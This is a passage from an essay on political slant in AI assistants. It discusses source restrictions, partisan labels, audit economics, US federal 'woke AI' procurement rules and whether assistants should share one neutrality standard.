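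A deployer can enforce a list of sources instead of merely suggesting it, but this can leave the assistant with outdated sources and fewer answers. Einarsson and colleagues also restricted the assistant to about 670 articles that experts had written for the service. Reviewers then objected to sources only for being out of date, but the articles were from 2011 to 2013 and the assistant often said it couldn't answer. With open web search it answered far more questions, but in 65 of the 187 answers reviewed (35%) it cited at least one source that reviewers flagged, usually as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Readers would have struggled to spot these cases, since an answer's fluency and relevance didn't predict whether its sources were sound. A record of the sites an assistant has cited would be more informative than the list in its instructions.

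Better evidence supports labelling partisan products, if the labels are worded well. Coloured source badges did little to make people discount He and colleagues' partisan bots, but Orchinik and Rand's warnings about manipulation made a chatbot much less persuasive. A label that reads "this chatbot is designed to persuade you" would therefore probably be more effective than a party logo.

A covertly partisan deployer won't label its product. Compulsory labels could even help it, because once honest partisans label theirs, people may assume that an app without a label is neutral. Someone therefore has to look for products that should have a label and don't.

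### Audits and how often they must succeed

*AI's Political Architecture* compares developers that measure their own bias to students who grade their own exams. Its author, Andrew Hall, wants outside organisations to set shared benchmarks, certify testing methods, and check the claims in model cards, the documents developers publish about their models. These organisations would judge how clearly a company explains its approach, but the company would still decide which questions are settled.

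Brookings says it is aware of no industry-wide benchmark for political bias. It also objects that outsiders can't tell how OpenAI and Anthropic developed their tests or whether a company could game them. This objection is less fair to Anthropic, which has released its test for others to use.

A certificate would need a date and a description of the method. In January 2025, Rozado combined four measures of bias to rank 20 conversational models. Grok ranked as the second least biased, and two of Google's Gemini models ranked as the most biased. Later that year, American raters judged Google's models more neutral than Grok. Both the models and the method had changed between the two tests, but a buyer who saw only a seal of approval would not have known that.

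Certifying a base model doesn't cover the apps that deployers build on it. Auditors would have to test each app while posing as ordinary users, because a deployer that recognised them could give them balanced answers. If 1 in 20 political answers were slanted and the auditors always recognised slant, they would need to check about 60 answers for a 95% chance of finding at least one slanted answer. And if the deployer slanted answers only in the last week before an election, auditors who tested the app earlier would find none.

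Catching a deployer deters it only if being caught costs enough. Suppose covert slant is worth $10,000 a month to a deployer. At the end of each month there is a probability p that auditors catch it, in which case it has to stop and loses $50,000 in cancelled contracts and legal bills. In each month that it keeps going, it expects to make

10,000 − 50,000p

dollars, so slant stops paying once p reaches 20%. Auditors who tested a quarter of all products each month and caught 80% of the slanted ones they tested would just manage that.

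| Value of a month of slant | Loss if caught | Monthly chance of being caught at which slant stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $50,000 | 20% |
| $10,000 | $20,000 | 50% |
| $10,000 | $5,000 | No chance is high enough |
| $60,000, just before an election | $50,000 | No chance is high enough |

An operator that can reopen under a new web address has little to lose, so it may be in the $5,000 row. Developers could give it more to lose by requiring a deposit from anyone who builds a political product. With $300,000 at stake, a 20% chance of being caught would be enough to deter it, even just before an election. But few honest local groups could afford that deposit.

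Auditors would also accuse innocent deployers. Suppose 20 of 1,000 products are covertly slanted, and a test catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 16 slanted products and 49 fair ones, so three quarters of the accusations are false. An accusation alone can lower an assistant's influence, as DiGiuseppe and Robison found with ChatGPT. The auditors could retest all 65 before naming anyone, which would leave about 13 slanted products and 2 fair ones if the errors were random. If the test had a consistent bias, like the AI judges that rated a balanced answer as left-leaning, the second round would repeat many of the first round's mistakes.

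A good certificate could still have an owner who can withdraw it, which the term "AI assistant" does not. Fishman and colleagues' model suggests that a shared name improves behaviour when the group can monitor and expel its members. But someone has to pay for the monitoring. If the certified companies pay, the certifier has a reason to be lenient, and if the government pays, politicians may want a say in what counts as neutral.

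### Washington's rules on "woke AI"

The United States government already has such a say over the models it buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order requires the models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" (quoted in Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. The exception is sensible because it allows slant that doesn't deceive anyone.

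The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) was responsible for putting the order into practice. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued that December, requires agencies to ask every vendor for its usage policy, a model card or something similar, guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. Agencies may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests, such as "prompt pairs", in which the tester makes the same request on behalf of opposing sides and compares the replies. If the vendor is reselling someone else's model, agencies can ask what it has changed. The guidance sets no measure of neutrality and no pass mark, and it lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

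The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) shows what this looks like in a contract. A contractor's AI may not favour a party, ideology or viewpoint unless the user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. The contractor has to test for bias, with prompt pairs where feasible, and check again every year that the system still complies. If it fails to fix a violation, the department can withhold payment. These terms cover the finished product as well as the base model, which is more than most published bias tests do. But the contractor does the testing, and the department sees a summary only if it asks. Lawfare criticises OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts a "free pass". (OMB did tell agencies to amend existing contracts where practicable.)

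By late 2026, agencies no longer agreed on the wording. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, had drafted a clause in March that named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of "ideological dogmas". According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft dropped that example and gave contractors written notice and a chance to fix problems before losing a contract. It kept the neutrality requirement. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June draft.

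GSA's final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it no longer bans partisan judgments and now requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to keep a model's answers factual and objective. But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. The text may change again, because a formal rulemaking will follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. On 20 October, the Pentagon told its buyers that complying with the original principles was mandatory and gave them template language to enforce them.

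There is a reasonable case for rules like these. A large customer can obtain system prompts and test results that no outside researcher could, and it can refuse to pay. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out that the federal government buys more goods and services than anyone else in the world, so its conditions can affect how companies develop their products. The guidance also mostly demands information and doesn't ban any particular model. If agencies published what they received, voters could use it too.

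The main objection is that the party in power benefits from deciding what counts as neutral. The order's examples of ideological bias, Brookings notes, include "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism", ideas that Republicans criticise and many Democrats accept. A Democratic president could draw up an equally selective list. In August, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations warned GSA that its draft invited political misuse because it left neutrality undefined and let the government use its own benchmarks. Much of that criticism still applies to the final clause, because officials decide what counts as unsolicited ideological content.

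A government that abused this power could gain more than any covert app. The app benefits from the reputation of assistants in general, but its answers reach only its own users. A president who persuaded the largest developers to adjust their models could influence hundreds of millions of conversations, and people would assume the answers were neutral. America.gov stopped discussing past elections after contradicting the president. A developer worried about a contract might decide that avoiding such subjects was safest, without anyone ordering it to lie.

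Officials can also enforce the rules selectively. Lawfare describes agencies continuing to adopt Grok after experts had warned the White House that its protections were below industry norms. This shows that agencies can keep buying a product that may not meet a written standard, but it doesn't show political favouritism, because the dispute was about safety and sexual images.

A narrower rule would require deployers to disclose their sponsor and their changes to the model, and leave judgments about slant to outsiders. This would give officials less power to abuse, but it would also do less to stop slant, because it would have the same limits as any disclosure rule.

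### One standard, or many open partisans

If people judged each assistant only on its own record, a scandal at one company would not hurt the others, and an unknown app could not benefit from other assistants' reputation. Openly partisan assistants would then be as unremarkable as openly partisan magazines. *AI's Political Architecture* describes the best version of this as a "healthy and competitive information ecosystem" in which models offer different, well-informed political views. Hall fears that a few billionaires would control the models instead.

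The history of newspapers is somewhat encouraging. Hall cites research by Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, who found that almost 90% of the urban American dailies that covered politics in 1870 advertised their connection to a party. In the twentieth century, as printing became cheaper and journalism became a profession, papers also began to compete by offering neutral facts. Readers of AI answers may want neutrality too. In the ratings that Hall collected with Westwood and Grimmer, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave the highest quality ratings to answers that seemed unslanted.

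But people don't always choose what they rate highly. When He and colleagues offered a left-wing and a right-wing bot, most liberals and most conservatives chose the one from their own side. Neither group could choose a neutral bot, so the two results don't contradict each other. An experiment that offered all three would better show how such a market would develop.

Rozado worries that people would use assistants that reinforce what they already believe, which would deepen polarisation. But he also worries that assistants that all lean the same way could make opinion more uniform and divide society into people who treat AI as an authority and people who see it as a tool of manipulation. He would prefer assistants that stick to facts and stay neutral on any lawful opinion about values, with independent organisations to monitor them.

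Even a partial split would make it much harder for political opponents to find an assistant they both trust to settle an argument. Suppose 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans all use and trust the same assistant. Any of the 2,500 possible pairs of opponents can ask it to settle an argument. If 30 people on each side move to a partisan assistant, 40% of the users remain, but they form only 400 pairs, or 16% of the original number.

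Whether a common standard is the opposite of separation depends on what it covers. Brookings wants a shared way to *measure* bias, which would also work with openly partisan products. Gab, for example, could publish a conservative score for Arya and lose nothing. A shared standard for *answers* goes further, because somebody would have to decide which questions are open and how to treat them fairly. Hall supports shared benchmarks but doesn't want experts to impose a single view of what counts as evidence.

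| | Common standard for answers | Separate brands, some openly partisan |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer with a good record | Shares the benefit with less careful rivals | Keeps the trust it earns |
| Honest newcomer | Gains trust by meeting the standard | Has to build trust from nothing |
| Openly partisan group | Has to drop its slant or go without approval | Can serve people who want its views |
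| Covert partisan app | Gains a lot if it can fake compliance | Gains little if people distrust unknown apps |
| Two opponents who want a referee | Can use almost any approved assistant | Need to agree on one |
| People with views outside both parties | Depend on whoever writes the standard | May find or build an assistant that takes them seriously |

Large developers gain the most from separation and honest newcomers the least, so the companies best placed to bring it about also have a commercial reason to want it. They can advertise their own fairness without anyone's permission. They may be tempted to do this by pointing out a rival's slant, but that might damage their own product too. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, warnings about ChatGPT also slightly hurt other chatbots.
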